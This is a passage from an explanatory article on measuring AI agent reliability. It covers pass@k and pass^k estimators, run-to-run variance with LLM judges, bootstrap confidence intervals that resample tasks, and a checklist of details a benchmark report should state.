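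An evaluator who runs each task several times can report the average success rate, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds (*pass@k*), and the chance that all $k$ succeed (*pass^k*). *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer needs a correct result. Pass@k suits tasks where something, such as unit tests for code, can pick out the successful attempt.

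If a task has $n$ trials and $c$ of them succeed, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},\qquad \text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. Suppose the four hotel runs were four trials by one agent. Three succeeded, so the average is 0.75. The four runs form six pairs. Three pairs (AB, AC and BC) contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

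Squaring the success rate instead gives 0.56. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this method's estimates are too high on average because it also pairs each run with itself. The difference shrinks as the number of trials grows.

Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on the other measures. If one agent has a 75% chance on every task, its pass@3 is 98% and its pass^3 is 42%. If another always succeeds on three-quarters of the tasks and never on the rest, both figures are 75%. Real agents fall in between, as *E-Bench*'s results from three trials per task show:

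| Model | Average (%) | At least one of three (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8 | 87.6 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0 | 83.0 | 57.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8 | 84.3 | 50.8 |
| Grok-4.5 | 66.1 | 80.5 | 52.3 |

Opus 4.8 has a higher average than Grok-4.5 but less often succeeds in all three attempts at a task. Someone who needs an agent to change customer records unsupervised might reasonably prefer Grok.

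Reporting only pass@k can also hide progress. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training on 507 business tasks. Its average success rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business, but the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant. The training seems to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

*Bank-World* (2026), which runs each of its 25 banking tasks eight times, points out that these measures predict future attempts only if the attempts are independent and the configuration is fixed. Attempts are not independent if the agent remembers earlier ones, and the configuration changes if the provider updates the model during the test. If the outcome is a graded score, the results also depend on the threshold for a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026) uses 0.75. Raising the threshold to 0.80 hardly changes its pass^3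 ranking (rank correlation 0.93), but raising it to 0.90 changes the ranking noticeably (0.74).

### The LiveMCPBench reruns

When an LLM judge decides the outcome, scores vary between runs for more than one reason. Vaghasiya and colleagues reran LiveMCPBench 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

That spread includes variation from both the agent and the judge, because every rerun produced new trajectories, key points and verdicts. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model than the one the benchmark's paper recommends, which may have added to the variation.

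The observed standard deviation of 5.4 points is slightly larger than independent tasks would be expected to produce. If each of the 95 tasks had an independent 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, and differences in difficulty between tasks would make it smaller. With 23 reruns the excess could be chance, but something could also have affected many tasks in the same run, such as a tool outage.

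To separate the sources of variation, an evaluator can save one set of trajectories and have the judge score it many times, first with the same key points and then with new ones each time. The first test measures variation in the verdicts alone, and the second adds variation from the key points. Any further variation in full reruns comes from the agent and its tools. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe such a test but did not run it.

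### An interval on the difference between two agents

More trials make an agent's score on each task more precise, but they don't add tasks. If $M$ is the number of tasks and $N$ the number of trials of each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average score as

$$\text{Var}=\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{q}{N}\right)$$

$\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and $q$ is the average variance of a single trial. Running more trials of each task reduces only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 trials of each, the standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 trials as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which makes the score look almost three times as precise as it is.

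An interval on the difference between two agents should therefore come from resampling tasks. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives a simple recipe:

1. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn task, keep all the trials of both agents.
3. Calculate the difference between the agents' average success rates.
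4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks once. Both succeed on 60, only the first succeeds on 12, only the second on 6, and both fail on 22. The first agent leads by 72% to 66%, but the interval on its six-point lead runs from about −2 to 14, so the second agent could be the better one. If the results came in the same proportions, the interval would exclude zero at roughly 190 tasks.

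In step 2, the evaluator keeps both agents' results on each task together because some tasks are hard for every agent. If the evaluator resampled each agent's tasks separately, the interval would widen to about −7 to 19.

Tasks that are variants of one another should also stay together during resampling. Liu and Han's 223 pairs share 151 original conversations, so they resampled the conversations rather than individual pairs. GPT-5.4 had the best score for deciding when to act and came first in 77.8% of the resamples. Adding this percentage to a table of close scores helps readers judge how secure first place is.

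These intervals account for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs. Mistakes in the reference calls or a lenient judge can shift every resample in the same direction, so the intervals don't account for them.

### What a report has to state

For other people to compare their numbers with a published table, the report needs to give:

- the exact model, harness, tools and temperature, and any instruction added to the prompt
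- the version of the benchmark, the tasks included, and how the overall score treats missing categories
- the rule for matching calls, including whether order, extra calls and optional arguments count
- for list scores, which list the evaluator scored, the source of the labels, the treatment of unlabelled items, the cutoff, and the gain and discount formulas
- how the evaluator decided the outcome, with the judge model, its criteria, whether they stay the same between runs, and the threshold for a pass
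- what counts as a step, which runs the average includes, the step limit and the share of runs that reached it
- tokens by type, and the date of any prices
- the number of trials per task, the value of $k$, and the treatment of system errors, which *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts as failures
- an interval on each difference that the report draws conclusions from, and the unit that the evaluator resampled
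- every component of a combined score, the weights, and the reason for them
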